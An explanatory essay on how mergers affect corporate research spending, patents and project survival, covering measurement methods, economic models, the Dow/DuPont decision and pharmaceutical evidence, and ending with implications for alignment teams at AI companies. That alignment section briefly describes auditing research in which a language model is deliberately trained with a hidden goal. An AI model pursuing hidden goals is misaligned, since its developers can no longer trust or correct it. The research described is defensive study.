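# What mergers do to corporate research, and what this implies for AI alignment research

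## How can anyone tell what a merger did to research?

When one company (the acquirer) buys another (the target), it takes over the target's laboratories, scientists and unfinished projects along with its products and customers. The new owner may leave the research alone, or it may cut the budget, drop projects, close a site, or manage the research in a way that makes scientists leave. Economists have tried to measure how mergers affect research, mostly in pharmaceuticals and technology, where companies spend heavily on research and development (R&D). The same question now arises for alignment research, the work inside AI companies on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

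Suppose a drug company with forty chemists and six projects sells itself to a larger one, and three years later twenty-five chemists and three projects remain. The economist Richard Gilbert points out in *Innovation Matters* (2020) that a merger leaves the R&D assets of both companies intact, at least for a while, and puts the decisions about them in one place. The losses came later, and some of them might have happened under the old owner too, perhaps because three of the six compounds didn't work. To know what the merger did, one would have to know what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe.

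### What kind of research, and what kind of deal

"R&D" covers activities that a new owner may treat differently. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the handbook behind official R&D statistics, divides R&D into three types. Basic research seeks new knowledge with no particular application in view, applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim, and experimental development uses existing knowledge, and adds to it, to make new products or improve old ones.

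Anyone who looks only at a company's total R&D spending could miss the loss of its basic research, because most of the money goes to development. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) reported in *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* that companies spent $568 billion on development (79%), $110 billion on applied research (15%) and $43 billion on basic research (6%) in 2023. A company with the average mix could dismiss all its basic researchers and its R&D total would fall by only 6%. If it moved the money into development, the total would not fall at all.

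Long-horizon research is research whose results people expect to be useful only after many years, if at all. It overlaps with basic research but is not the same. Some of it falls under what the manual calls "oriented basic research", such as work on energy-saving technologies by people who have no specific use in mind but know which problem they hope someone will eventually solve.

What economists ask also depends on the kind of deal. In a horizontal merger, two companies combine that sell competing products or may come to sell them. Their research programmes often overlap, so economists ask whether the combined company does less research than the two did separately. When a large company buys a small one, only one project may matter, and economists ask whether the buyer continues it. They call the purchase a killer acquisition if the buyer's purpose was to stop a competing project. *Mergers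 and Investments*, a survey of the economics by Lefouili and Madio (2025), treats the two situations separately, partly because a start-up's founders may have begun their research in the hope of selling the company. Some of the purchase's effect therefore comes before it happens, and a study of what happened afterwards cannot measure that part.

Many datasets mix purchases of rivals with purchases of suppliers and of companies in unrelated industries. *Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions* (Haucap and Stiebale, 2023) gives the example of a study of US manufacturers from 1980 to 2003. The study found that mergers went together with more innovation, but its data could not be used to separate the three kinds of deal.

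### What the measures pick up

R&D spending is the easiest measure to find, because listed companies publish it. It measures effort but is a weak measure of results. If two companies were each building the same testing facility, they need only one after they merge, and the saving looks the same as a cut in research. Acquirers also tend not to report the target's spending separately once they combine the accounts.

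R&D intensity is R&D spending divided by sales. NCSES put it at 5.1% for US companies that did or funded R&D in 2023, and at 17.8% for makers of pharmaceuticals. Dividing by sales lets us compare large and small companies, but the ratio also moves when sales move. A company that spends 18 on R&D and sells 100 has an intensity of 18%. If a merger lets it raise prices so that sales reach 120, the intensity drops to 15% even though the company hasn't cut any research.

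Patents are a closer measure of research results than spending is, and since each patent belongs to a technology field, an economist can follow a line of work even after the companies' accounts have merged. But Gilbert (2018), in *Five Not So Easy Pieces to Make Antitrust Work for Innovation*, warns that patent counts, like R&D spending, are only indirectly related to innovation. Haucap and Stiebale point out that companies in most digital markets often don't patent their research. They add that merged companies with related technologies may file patents to keep others from developing competing technologies, so more patents could mean less research in the industry.

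To separate important patents from trivial ones, economists count how often later patents cite them. This helps, but citations take years to accumulate, and they can move in the opposite direction from the number of patents. Lefouili and Madio describe a study by Bennato and colleagues (2021) of two mergers in 2012 that took the hard disk industry from five companies to three. R&D spending rose, the number of patents fell, and citations per patent rose. The fall in patents might reflect less duplicated work and fewer defensive filings, or it might be a real loss. Haucap and Stiebale summarise the same study differently, reporting gains in spending, patents and new products at some of the firms and a mixed picture at others. Valentini (2012) found roughly the reverse among US makers of medical devices and photographic equipment, where mergers raised the number of patents but lowered their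 impact, originality and generality, which are scores of how much and how widely a patent matters.

Unsurprisingly, then, studies reach different conclusions. *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions on pharmaceutical innovation* (2025) says the few existing studies of drug mergers have mixed results, which depend on the measure of innovation, the period and the set of deals.

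A more direct approach is to track which named projects continue after a merger. This works in pharmaceuticals, where regulation makes much of the pipeline public, and it can reveal cancellations that don't show up in the R&D total. But most research projects fail anyway, so a list of cancelled projects means little without a comparison to similar projects that weren't acquired. Malek, Seldeslachts and Veugelers (2022) made this comparison for diabetes drugs and found that acquired projects were more likely to end, on average (discussed in Haucap and Stiebale). This method still leaves out projects that the scientists would have started later but never did.

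Scientific papers are probably the best evidence of basic research because, according to the OECD manual, its results usually appear in journals and are not generally sold. But a company can keep doing research and stop publishing it, so the fall in papers that researchers have observed after acquisitions could mean less research, more secrecy, or both.

### Compared with what?

Even with a good measure, comparing the same company before and after a deal will mislead, because companies don't merge at random. Pharmaceutical companies often merge because they have too few promising drugs in development. Such a company might well have shrunk its R&D even without a deal.

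The usual remedy is a method called difference-in-differences. The economist takes the change in merged companies and subtracts the change, over the same years, in similar companies that did not merge. Say that R&D at the merged companies falls from 100 to 85, a change of minus 15. At the unmerged companies it falls from 100 to 95, a change of minus 5. Whatever caused those 5 points (a recession, or a bad decade for chemistry) presumably hit the merged companies too, so the estimated effect of merging is

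(85 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −10.

Everything hangs on the word "similar". The subtraction is only right if the unmerged companies show what the merged ones would have done on their own, and the arithmetic gives no warning when they do not. Here is the same fall from 100 to 85 set against different comparison companies, all with invented numbers:

| Comparison companies | Their R&D, before and after | Estimated effect of merging |
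|---|---|---|
| Equally weak pipelines | 100 → 95 | −10 |
| Strong pipelines | 100 → 105 | −20 |
| Pipelines in even worse shape | 100 → 80 | +5 |

Nothing about the merged companies changes from row to row. A poor choice of comparison doubles the damage or turns it into a benefit.

Economists therefore match each merged company with an unmerged one that was similar before the deal. A common method, propensity score matching, uses characteristics such as size and past R&D to estimate how likely each company was to merge, then pairs each merged company with an unmerged one that had a nearly equal estimated likelihood. It also helps to check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the deal. Ornaghi (2009) studied large drug mergers between 1998 and 2004 and reported that the groups did follow similar trends beforehand and diverged afterwards.

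Danzon and colleagues (2007) show how much this matters with real data. They studied drug and biotechnology companies from 1988 to 2001. Lefouili and Madio report that when Danzon and colleagues treated mergers as if they happened at random, R&D grew more slowly after a merger, but when they adjusted for how likely each company had been to merge, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

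Matching has weaknesses too. It can only use what is on record, and a company's accounts won't show that its board knows its best drug is about to fail a trial. A close rival is the obvious match because it is so similar, but the merger may change the rival's research too. Haucap and colleagues (2019) studied drug mergers that the European Commission had reviewed, comparing the merged companies and their rivals with companies that no merger had affected. Within four years, patenting had dropped by more than 40% at the merged companies and by 25% at their rivals. Using those rivals as the comparison group would have shown an effect of about 15 percentage points and missed most of the decline.

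### Three limits that better statistics will not remove

Lefouili and Madio take from the 2022 edition of Gilbert's book a list of three problems that affect studies of this kind in general.

Competition authorities block or modify the mergers that worry them most, so economists mainly observe the ones that seemed tolerable. For example, when Dow and DuPont merged in 2017, the European Commission made them sell off almost all of DuPont's global R&D organisation first, because it expected the merged company to drop some of its pesticide research. Data on the merged company therefore cannot show what it would have done with those laboratories. Some indirect evidence suggests that this screening matters. Morzenti (2022), as summarised by Haucap and Stiebale, used a 2000 change in US rules that exempted hundreds of smaller mergers from notifying the authorities, and estimated that un-notified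 mergers led to 30% less patenting. Small deals may be unusual in other ways, but the result fits the idea that the average reviewed merger appears less harmful to research than the average merger would be without review.

Companies that merge also differ from those that don't, which is the matching problem again. Gilbert argues that a suitable comparison group can be hard to find, and no statistical technique can make up for the lack of one.

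Another problem is that few studies run long enough. Desyllas and Hughes (2009) followed 2,624 acquisitions of US high-technology companies for three years. R&D intensity first fell and then rose, so a study that stopped after the first year would have found only the fall. Three or four years may be enough to detect a budget that falls and then recovers.

Such a short follow-up period is far from enough for long-horizon research, and of the three limits this one most weakens conclusions about such work. If an acquirer stops a project in its second year that would have produced something usable in its twelfth, a study that ends in the fourth year will record the money saved but miss the loss, which comes eight years later. The study may even show an improvement, because the company now gets the same number of patents from a smaller budget. For this kind of research, people can measure only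 inputs and early traces in time, such as staff, money, papers and whether the project still exists.

### Alignment research

Alignment research includes checking whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, as well as making them do so. In one kind of experiment, researchers train a language model to have a hidden goal, then test whether colleagues who don't know the goal can work it out, and with which tools. If the experiment goes well, it produces a method of inspection that might work on later, more capable models.

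That is useful to the company, since customers would rather not have a system with hidden goals. But the method may not be needed for years, and if the researchers publish it, every competitor can use it without paying. Economists call such unpaid benefits to others spillovers. Whoever buys an AI company therefore starts paying for this group at once, while much of the benefit may come late and go to other people. It is an open question whether the buyer would keep paying, and none of the studies above looked at an alignment team.

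A merger's effect on alignment research would also be hard to measure. An alignment team probably produces few patents, its budget is part of the company's total R&D spending, and there is no public record, like the one for drug trials, that would show outsiders when a project had stopped. Outsiders would mostly have to rely on the team's papers and the movements of its staff.

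## Why would a merged company do less research, or more?

In a model, economists can give two laboratories a single owner and change nothing else, which is impossible with real companies. They use such models to work out what an owner who cares only about profit would do with the second laboratory. The answers depend heavily on the assumptions, so it helps to work through one case with numbers.

In an older debate about competition in general, Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that companies with market power have more reason to innovate, because they have few rivals who could compete the profits away. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to, because it makes money whether it innovates or not. Suppose a new product would earn 100 and replace an old one that earns 60. The monopolist who owns the old product would gain only 40 from the invention, while a newcomer would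 gain 100. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect.

The two arguments are compatible. Lefouili and Madio, following the economist Carl Shapiro, explain that Arrow wrote about competition before an innovation, which gives companies a reason to try, and Schumpeter about competition after it, which reduces the reward. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2005) put both effects into one model and found that innovation first rises with competition and then falls. We can't infer much about mergers from this, because studies of this kind measure competition by the number of competitors or the similarity of their products, while a merger also lets one owner coordinate what two laboratories do.

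### Two laboratories, one owner

Federico, Langus and Valletti (2017), in *A Simple Model of Mergers and Innovation*, modelled that coordination. Several identical companies each run one lab and choose how hard to try, which sets the lab's probability of discovering a new product. A company that succeeds alone earns 1. If two succeed, each earns at most a half, and if three or more succeed, competition reduces their profits to zero. Companies earn nothing without the new product, so Arrow's replacement effect does not arise.

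Federico and colleagues proved that, in their model, when two companies merge and keep both labs, the merged company puts less effort into each lab than the separate companies did. Its remaining rivals put in more. Whether the industry's total effort falls depends on how many companies there are; in their numerical example, it fell when there were fewer than about 30. Consumers lose whether or not total effort falls, because if both of the merged company's labs succeed, their products no longer compete on price.

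The reason is easier to see with two labs and invented numbers. Each lab chooses its probability of success, p, and pays (c/2)p² for it, so a higher c means that success gets expensive faster. A lab that succeeds alone earns 100. If both succeed, each earns 30. Lab 1 on its own therefore expects a profit of

p₁(100 − 70p₂) − (c/2)p₁².

The first lab raises its chance of success, p₁, until the cost of a small further increase equals the expected gain, which happens when 100 − 70p₂ = cp₁. The second lab does the same, so both choose p = 100/(c + 70). If c = 180, each lab has a 0.40 chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

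Now one owner buys both. Assume for the moment that if both labs succeed, the owner sells both products and earns 30 + 30. Its expected profit is

100(p₁ + p₂) − 140p₁p₂ − (c/2)(p₁² + p₂²).

If the joint owner runs both labs equally, it chooses p = 100/(c + 140), or 0.31 each. The 140 is the full loss from a double success, which brings in 60 where two sole successes would have brought in 200. An independent lab counted only its own half of that loss, 70, and ignored the effect of its success on the other lab. Under joint ownership, the chance of at least one success falls from 0.64 to 0.53, and research spending falls from 28.8 to 17.6.

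But why run both labs equally? Denicolò and Polo (2018), in *Duplicative research, mergers and innovation*, pointed out that Federico and colleagues had assumed this and that it isn't always the best plan. In the example, write s for the sum p₁ + p₂. The owner's profit can then be rearranged as

100s − (c/2)s² + (c − 140)p₁p₂.

For a given s, the product p₁p₂ is largest when the labs are equal and zero when one is shut. So the owner wants two equal labs if c is above 140 and only one if c is below 140.

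When c = 130, independent labs each choose a 0.50 chance of success, which gives a 0.75 chance that at least one succeeds. A merged owner who kept both labs would choose 0.37 for each and make a profit of 37.0. Closing one lab and running the other at 100/130 = 0.77 raises the profit to 38.5. The chance of at least one success then rises slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77, and spending rises from 32.5 to 38.5. The merged company therefore does a little more research with one lab than the independent companies did with two, so a lab closure alone does not show that research has fallen.

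Whether a merged company does better to split research equally between two labs or concentrate it in one depends on how steeply costs rise as a lab's chance of success increases. Splitting the work saves money because the first gains in each lab's chance of success are the cheapest, but the labs sometimes make the same discovery twice. The saving outweighs the cost of duplication when costs rise steeply, but not when they rise gently, because one lab can then do nearly everything and the other mostly produces duplicates. Denicolò and Polo show that equal effort is best only if a lab's probability of failure is a log-convex function of its spending, which roughly means that the returns to extra money fall off fast enough. In the cases they solved, mergers reduced research on inventions of small value and increased it on valuable ones.

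The example has a weak point, which is the 60. An owner with two successful products that undercut each other would normally shelve one, or raise both prices, and earn the full 100. Both papers assume it does. The chance of at least one success then comes out differently:

| Cost c | Independent labs | Merged, double success earns 60 | Merged, double success earns 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.64 | 0.53 (two labs at 0.31) | 0.59 (two labs at 0.36) |
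| 130 | 0.75 | 0.77 (one lab at 0.77) | 0.68 (two labs at 0.43) |
| 90 | 0.86 | 1.00 (one lab) | 1.00 (one lab) |

With the full 100, a double success costs the owner less, so the owner closes a lab only when c is below 100. At c = 130, the owner keeps both labs open and innovation falls. Even with the same costs, whether the merger helps or hurts innovation depends on what the owner does with a spare product.

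D'Annunzio and colleagues (2025), whom Lefouili and Madio summarise, give a test for a merger of the only two companies in a market. Leaving aside spillovers and savings, the merger raises innovation if and only if a second success adds more to the owner's profit than each competitor would have earned when both succeeded. In the example, each competitor would have earned 30, but the second success adds nothing to the owner's profit or reduces it by 40, so the merger does not raise innovation. If the owner could earn 140 from both successes, the second would add 40, and with c = 180 each lab's effort would rise from 0.40 to 0.42.

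Both sides of this exchange had an interest in the question. Federico and Langus worked at the European Commission, which reviews mergers, and Valletti was its chief economist. Denicolò and Polo disclose that their paper came from a project sponsored by Compass Lexecon, an economic consultancy, and the law firm Baker McKenzie. But anyone can check the algebra, and the two results are consistent once the assumption about equal labs is made explicit.

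### Knowledge that leaks

Now suppose a success in lab 1 also gives the other lab's owner knowledge worth 20. If lab 1 is independent, it ignores that 20 when it sets its budget, but a company that owned both labs would count it. Gilbert added such spillovers to the model in a 2019 paper. According to Lefouili and Madio, he found that without spillovers a merger could raise or lower research spending but left consumers worse off, because higher prices outweighed any gain. With spillovers that helped imitators or made follow-on inventions possible, a merger could raise spending across the industry and benefit consumers. Federico and colleagues had limited their claim to mergers without such effects.

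Appropriability is the share of a discovery's value that its owner can keep. A merger increases it only for benefits that pass between the two merging companies. If a company publishes a result that ten others can use and then merges with one of them, the other nine still benefit without paying. The spillover argument for mergers is therefore rather weak for research whose value goes mostly to the whole industry or the public.

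### Fewer approaches

The single lab in the example reaches 0.77 because more spending always raises its chance of success. At c = 90 success is even certain, which is impossible for a real laboratory. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a lab's approach is wrong, so that no budget can raise its chance of success above 0.60. With c = 130, and 60 for a double success, the owner now runs one lab at 0.60 and the other at 0.12. The chance of at least one success is 0.65, compared with 0.75 for independent labs. The merger's small gain becomes a loss because the second lab was a hedge against the first lab's approach being wrong.

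A merged company loses little by closing one of two labs that are trying the same thing, so the effect of a merger also depends on whether the labs' projects tend to fail together. Denicolò and Polo note that a merger is more likely to increase innovation when the projects' outcomes are positively correlated than when they are negatively correlated.

Igor Letina (2016) asked how companies choose their research approaches. In his model, as Lefouili and Madio describe it, every project has the same chance of success but some cost more to develop. Many companies choose the cheap ones, so a company that wants to avoid competition may pick an expensive one that nobody else is trying. A merger weakens that motive, and companies fund a narrower range of projects. In Gilbert's 2019 model, mergers also tend to reduce variety. Letina cites a case where this concern arose, the planned merger of Lockheed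 Martin and Northrop Grumman. The US Department of Justice opposed it in 1998, with the Defense Department's support, largely because it threatened the diversity of research.

A merger can also move money between projects without changing the total. Moraga-González and colleagues (2022) assumed that companies divide a fixed research budget between two projects. A company that puts more into one project makes that project harder for a rival to win and the other easier. A merged company takes both effects into account and shifts money towards the relatively more profitable project. Lefouili and Madio report that consumers gain if that project's value is easier for the company to capture than the other's, and lose if it is harder.

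### Waiting for someone else to find out

All the models above have a single round of research. *The Effect of Mergers on Innovation* (Das, Mayskaya and Nikandrova, 2025) models research over time. Two companies explore a line of research that may or may not work, and each watches the other's efforts. The longer both go without success, the more pessimistic they become. If one succeeds, both learn that the line works, and either may then pursue a second, partly competing invention.

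Das and colleagues find that a merger can suppress a second, competing invention. Suppose the first invention is worth 100 while it has no competitor, but once a second exists, the first is worth 70 and the second 50. Before research costs, an independent company would gain 50 from developing the second. A company that owned both would gain only 20, because the pair is worth 120 and it already has 100. This is cannibalisation, in which one of a company's products takes sales from another. If the research is expected to cost 30, the independent company goes ahead and the joint owner stops. Both would go ahead if the expected cost were below 20, and neither would if it were above 50.

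The merger also encourages the first invention, for two reasons. First, the joint owner expects to keep more of the profit, since no outsider can make the second invention. Second, competing companies that have become doubtful slow down, each hoping the other will spend the money to find out whether the idea works. A single owner has nobody to wait for, so it carries on at full speed until it succeeds or gives up.

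Both benefits are larger when success is less certain at the outset, so Das and colleagues conclude that mergers do less harm to speculative research than to research with a clear path ahead. This offers only limited encouragement for long-horizon research, because in the model the first invention always earns its owner a profit, and when that profit is too small to cover the cost of the research, nobody does it, whoever owns the labs. Their real-world example also matches the model only loosely. They suggest that Google's slowness to release language models before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 shows companies holding back under uncertainty. But by their own account, Google had already built such models and was unsure about demand, which is different from waiting for a rival to show that the research can work.

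A cancelled project that competed with an existing product is fairly easy to spot, but it is hard to tell that a new kind of product would never have existed without the merger. Studies that find research declined after drug mergers, such as those by Ornaghi and by Haucap and colleagues, may therefore make mergers look worse for research than they are.

### When the answer depends on the odds

Is there a rule that covers these cases? Moraga-González and Motchenkova (2026), in *Mergers and R&D Investment*, come closest, for two companies that merge and keep both labs. They separate two situations. If the partner's project has succeeded, a lab that innovates is catching up. If the partner's has failed, the lab is pulling ahead. For each situation they take what an innovation adds to the merged company's total profit and subtract what it would have added to an independent company's profit. Call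 the difference K₁ when the partner succeeds and K₂ when it fails, and let β be each lab's chance of success before the merger. When effort changes only the chance of success, the merger raises effort if

βK₁ + (1 − β)K₂ > 0.

In the two-lab example where a double success is worth 60, K₁ is (60 − 100) − 30 = −70. K₂ is zero because a sole success is worth 100 to either kind of owner. The sum is negative for any β, so effort falls.

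The effect of a merger is more complicated when companies already sell something and earn money even if their research fails. If an independent company pulls ahead, its rival may cut prices, which reduces the gain. A merged company doesn't have that problem, so K₂ can be positive while K₁ is negative. With K₁ = −30 and K₂ = 10, for instance, the merger raises effort if β is below 0.25 and lowers it if β is above. Moraga-González and Motchenkova also found a standard market model in which the signs are reversed and the merger raises effort only if success was already likely, so mergers don't always favor research that is unlikely to succeed.

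Small changes in the market also matter. In one model of quality improvements, a merger raised research in some cases where buyers paid little attention to price, and lowered it in some where they were very sensitive to price. At a value in between, the result depended on how steeply research costs rose. When the labs could learn from each other's work after the merger, the owner always had more reason to invest. When the companies started out unequal, total research could go up while one of the two divisions was cut, and the staff of a small acquired company might care more about that than about the total.

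### Dow and DuPont

Regulators have to decide cases without knowing most of these quantities. In August 2016, the European Commission opened an in-depth investigation into the planned merger of Dow and DuPont, two large American chemical companies that both developed pesticides. According to the legal news service Out-Law, the Commission feared a loss of innovation in an industry where only five companies worldwide were active throughout the R&D process.

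Das and colleagues summarise the Commission's reasoning as cannibalisation. Before the merger, each company developed pesticides partly to win sales from the other. Afterwards, a new pesticide might take sales from the merged company's own products. Kerber (2018), in *Dow/DuPont*, describes how the Commission built its case from economic theory and the companies' internal documents about their plans with and without the merger. The Commission expected the merged company to drop or redirect work in many "innovation spaces", areas of research that might lead to competing products, and to do less research overall in the longer run. It did not expect rivals to make up the difference, and it did not accept that efficiencies from the merger would offset the loss.

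The European Commission approved the merger of Dow and DuPont in March 2017 on condition that DuPont sell large parts of its pesticide business, including its global research organisation. The competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, said the decision protected both price competition and innovation in safer products (Fortune, 2017). Forbes, Hughes and Sangha (2018) note in *Understanding the new frontier for merger control and innovation* that the Commission had never before required a company to sell its global R&D. According to AgroPages' *European Commission approved Dow/DuPont merger*, DuPont kept its work on seed treatments and nematicides (chemicals against roundworms), along with its late-stage projects and the people needed for them, so the buyer got the research that was furthest from earning money.

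The buyer was FMC, another American chemical company, which gave DuPont its nutrition business as part of the deal. Chemistry World's *To satisfy competition concerns, DuPont will swap crop protection R&D assets* reported doubts about whether the assets would be viable and whether FMC could handle the technology. Petit (2018) lists FMC among the companies that had earlier stopped discovering and developing new pesticides. In the models, this is partly an advantage, because a company with little research of its own has less overlap to eliminate, but it also means that the Commission entrusted the laboratories to a company that had once decided such research wasn't worth doing.

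Critics mostly attacked the theory. The consultancy RBB Economics called the Commission's concern much broader and more speculative than in earlier cases such as Pfizer's purchase of Hospira, because it covered R&D in general and products that did not yet exist. Denicolò and Polo (2019) describe a shift from judging products close to market, whose effects an authority can predict fairly well, to judging "innovation markets". Das and colleagues object that the Commission treated appropriability as a matter of patent protection, overlooking that an invention is worth less to its owner when similar ones follow.

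The models don't support a general presumption that mergers between rivals reduce research, so these objections count against such a presumption. They count less against this particular decision, because the Commission also had the companies' own plans, and a plan to stop a project is evidence about that project whichever model is right.

Mario Draghi's 2024 report to the European Commission recommended letting merging companies defend a deal on the ground that it helps innovation. In December 2026 the Commission adopted new merger guidelines, which apply to deals notified from January 2027. The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target "killer acquisitions" and market power threats* (2026) reports that the guidelines give innovation more weight, add detail on how the Commission will assess claimed benefits, and cover killer acquisitions for the first time.

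### Debt, savings targets and disruption

In all these models, the owner funds any research expected to pay for itself. Real owners have other constraints, such as savings targets. Dow and DuPont expected their merger to save about $3 billion, according to Biofuels Digest's *The European Commission grants conditional merger clearance to Dow and DuPont*. Chemistry World reported that DuPont had already begun reorganising its R&D, with significant redundancies in Delaware, where it had its central laboratory. Selling the pesticide research to FMC addressed the overlap between the companies, but not the savings target.

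A spending target can reduce research more than cannibalisation does. In the two-lab example with c = 180, the merged owner wanted to spend 17.6 on research. If its managers have promised investors to spend no more than 10, each lab's chance of success drops to 0.24, and the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 0.53 to 0.42. Debt can have the same effect, because interest is due on a schedule and research takes a long time to earn money.

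The models leave out disruption and assume that a lab works as well the day after the merger as the day before. If good people leave, or projects stall while managers decide who reports to whom, the same money buys less research. If we raise c from 180 to 220 to represent this, the owner's best plan gives a 0.48 chance of success, even though nobody has set out to cut anything.

Both problems can arise even when the two companies aren't rivals. If the labs' products don't compete, each success earns 100 whatever the other lab does, and both labs choose p = 100/c before and after the merger. The buyer then has no reason to cut research under this theory, but it may still do so to repay a loan.

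## Do companies spend less on research after they merge?

Most studies of large mergers find that the merged company spends less on R&D than similar companies that stayed separate, and that its number of patents falls more than its spending. Estimates of the fall in spending range from about 5% to 20%. Economists disagree about how much of the fall would have happened without the merger, and some find no fall, or a rise.

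### Borrowed money

In the early 1990s, the management scholar Michael Hitt and colleagues argued that companies that grow by acquisition tend to neglect their own research, partly because deals take up managers' time and leave the company in debt. Bronwyn Hall's work on US companies gave less support to the idea that merging itself harms research. *M&A and R&D* (Szücs, 2011) lists a 1991 study by Hall among those that found mostly insignificant effects.

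In Desyllas and Hughes's sample of US high-technology acquisitions, R&D intensity fell when the acquirer's debt grew quickly, which they attributed to tighter finances and short-term thinking. But acquirers that already carried a lot of debt made larger gains in R&D productivity, the results of their R&D relative to its cost. The published version, *Do high technology acquirers become more innovative?* (2010), attributes those gains to closer monitoring.

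Ornaghi, in *Mergers and Innovation* (2006), a working paper on drug companies, has a model that shows how costlier money affects research. In a simplified version, a company that spends x on research gets kxᵃ patents, each worth v. The exponent a is below 1 because each extra dollar produces less than the one before. A dollar costs the company ρ, which is 1 if it uses its own cash and more if it has to raise money outside. The company earns most when it spends

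x = (avk / ρ)^(1/(1 − a)).

With a = 0.5, research spending is proportional to 1/ρ², where ρ is the cost of research money. If a company uses up its cash on a takeover and then has to pay 10% more for that money, it will cut research spending by 17%, and its patents will fall by 9%.

Patents per dollar rise by 10% in this example because the company stopped paying for its least productive research, not because anyone found a better way to do research. So when a study reports that research became more productive after a merger, as Desyllas and Hughes did for indebted acquirers, the companies may only have done less of it.

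### Across industries

Szücs has the broadest study that separates acquirers from targets. It covers mergers reported to the European Commission or the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) between 1990 and 2009, with full R&D figures for 265 acquirers and 133 targets in 38 industries. Szücs used three methods to match these companies with unmerged ones that had similar R&D, size and profitability the year before the merger, and followed them for up to six years.

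The targets' R&D grew more slowly than that of the matched companies in each of the five years after the deal. The acquirers' R&D growth showed no clear change at first. It weakened from the third year, but only the fifth-year difference was significant under all three kinds of matching.

R&D intensity, the share of sales spent on R&D, fell in both groups. Before the merger it was almost 8% for acquirers and close to 13% for targets. In the 2011 draft, the eventual reduction is almost 5% for acquirers and 6–7% for targets. These are probably percentages of the ratio itself, because Szücs worked in logarithms. In that case the reductions are small, and an acquirer that started at 8% would end up at about 7.6%. Haucap and Stiebale give a much larger figure for the targets' actual spending, a reduction of 7–10% a year, which would leave a target's research budget 30–40% smaller after five years.

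The draft interpreted the falling ratios of R&D to sales as a weaker incentive to innovate for both acquirers and targets. The published version, *M&A and R&D* (Szücs, 2014), is more cautious, saying that targets substantially cut their R&D, while the acquirers' ratio fell because their sales rose sharply. Combining the two companies' accounts can't explain the acquirers' lower ratio, at least on these averages. If an acquirer with sales of 1,000 and R&D of 80 absorbs a target with sales of 100 and R&D of 13, its ratio rises from 8% to about 8.5%.

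The target figures, though, leave out companies that the buyer closed or completely absorbed in the first year, because Szücs could follow a target only if it still existed as a company with its own accounts. This is why the sample has twice as many acquirers as targets.

A target's R&D can also shrink because the buyer moves the work elsewhere. Stiebale's *Cross-Border M&As and Innovative Activity of Acquiring and Target Firms* examines European companies that merged across borders. Innovation in the combined company rose considerably, mainly through inventors in the acquirer's country, while innovation in the target's country tended to decline. Haucap and Stiebale add that the same research found negative effects when both companies were in one country, and they suspect that cross-border deals do better because they open new markets.

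Studies of smaller samples have found both increases and decreases. Szücs reports that Bertrand (2009) found significantly larger R&D budgets at 123 French companies three years after they were bought in cross-border deals, and that Stiebale and Reize (2011) found a decline among 304 German targets. Cassiman and colleagues (2005) looked at only 31 mergers, but in more detail. They found that R&D rose when the two companies' technologies complemented each other and fell when one technology could substitute for the other.

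The theory of duplicated research predicts that companies will spend less on research after they merge, and several studies of drug companies support this. But Bena and Li (2014), who looked at a broad set of industries, found that mergers raised innovation and that the gains were larger when the companies' technologies overlapped. This may be because their sample was not limited to mergers between competitors. When two companies use related technology but don't sell rival products, the buyer gets the shared knowledge without the companies' products taking sales from each other.

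Stiebale and Szücs (2019), in *Mergers and Market Power*, studied how mergers affect the merging companies' rivals. The final version, from 2022, covers 194 mergers that European authorities cleared between 1999 and 2007. Lefouili and Madio report that the rivals' markups (prices relative to costs) rose by 2–4% compared with matched companies elsewhere, and that their investment and innovation fell from about two years after approval. In the simplest model of two laboratories under one owner, the remaining rivals instead do more research after a merger. A rival gets none of the merger's cost savings, so its higher markup is probably a sign of weaker competition. Stiebale and Szücs did not measure research at the merging companies, so we can't tell from their results whether research fell across the whole industry.

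### The large drug mergers

Ornaghi's working paper covers 27 mergers between large drug companies from 1988 to 2004 (Lefouili and Madio give the starting year as 1998). The mergers include Glaxo's purchase of Wellcome and Pfizer's purchases of Warner-Lambert and Pharmacia. The paper compares the merged companies with every other large drug company, except makers of generics, whose stock market value exceeded $1 billion at some point in the period. For the year of the merger and each of the next three, it estimates how much faster or slower the merged companies grew than the rest. The last column adds up the four years.

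| Difference in growth, percentage points (approximate) | Merger year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Accumulated difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D spending | −5.1 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −7.6 | −20% |
| Patents | −17 | +6 | −13 | −31 | −42% |
| Sales | −1.6 | −3.2 | −4.2 | −6.4 | −14% |
| Employees | −3.9 | −8.3 | −7.5 | −3.6 | −21% |

The patent figures vary a lot from year to year, more than the R&D figures do. The patent figures for years 1 and 2 are not statistically significant on their own.

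A merged company with a 20% shortfall could still be spending more on research than before. Across the whole sample, R&D grew by about 9% a year after inflation. At that rate, a company that started at 100 would be spending about 146 after four years, and a merged company about 116.

*Mergers and innovation in big pharma* (Ornaghi, 2009), the published version of the working paper, reached the same conclusion using a matched comparison group. Later summaries differ on the size of the declines. *Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation* (Ornaghi and Cassi, 2026) reports that R&D fell by 5–10% and patents by 10–20% in the three years after an acquisition, whereas Haucap and Stiebale report declines of about 6% in R&D and more than 25% in patents. The R&D figures in both summaries are close to the yearly differences in the working paper. If they too are yearly, the total loss after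 three years is much larger than the summaries imply.

Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale (2019), in *How mergers affect innovation*, studied 65 drug mergers that the European Commission reviewed between 1991 and 2007. Ornaghi and Cassi summarise the results as falls of around 20% in R&D and 30% in patents. Haucap and Stiebale later put the fall in patents above 40%. Fierce Pharma's *It's official pharma mergers hurt innovation and not only for dealmakers*, a trade press report on an earlier version, put the fall at more than 30% for the merged companies. For their rivals, it reported both a 7% fall in "innovation output" and a fall of over 20% in patents and R&D spending. The size of the effect evidently depends on the version and the measure, but in every version research fell at both the merged companies and their rivals.

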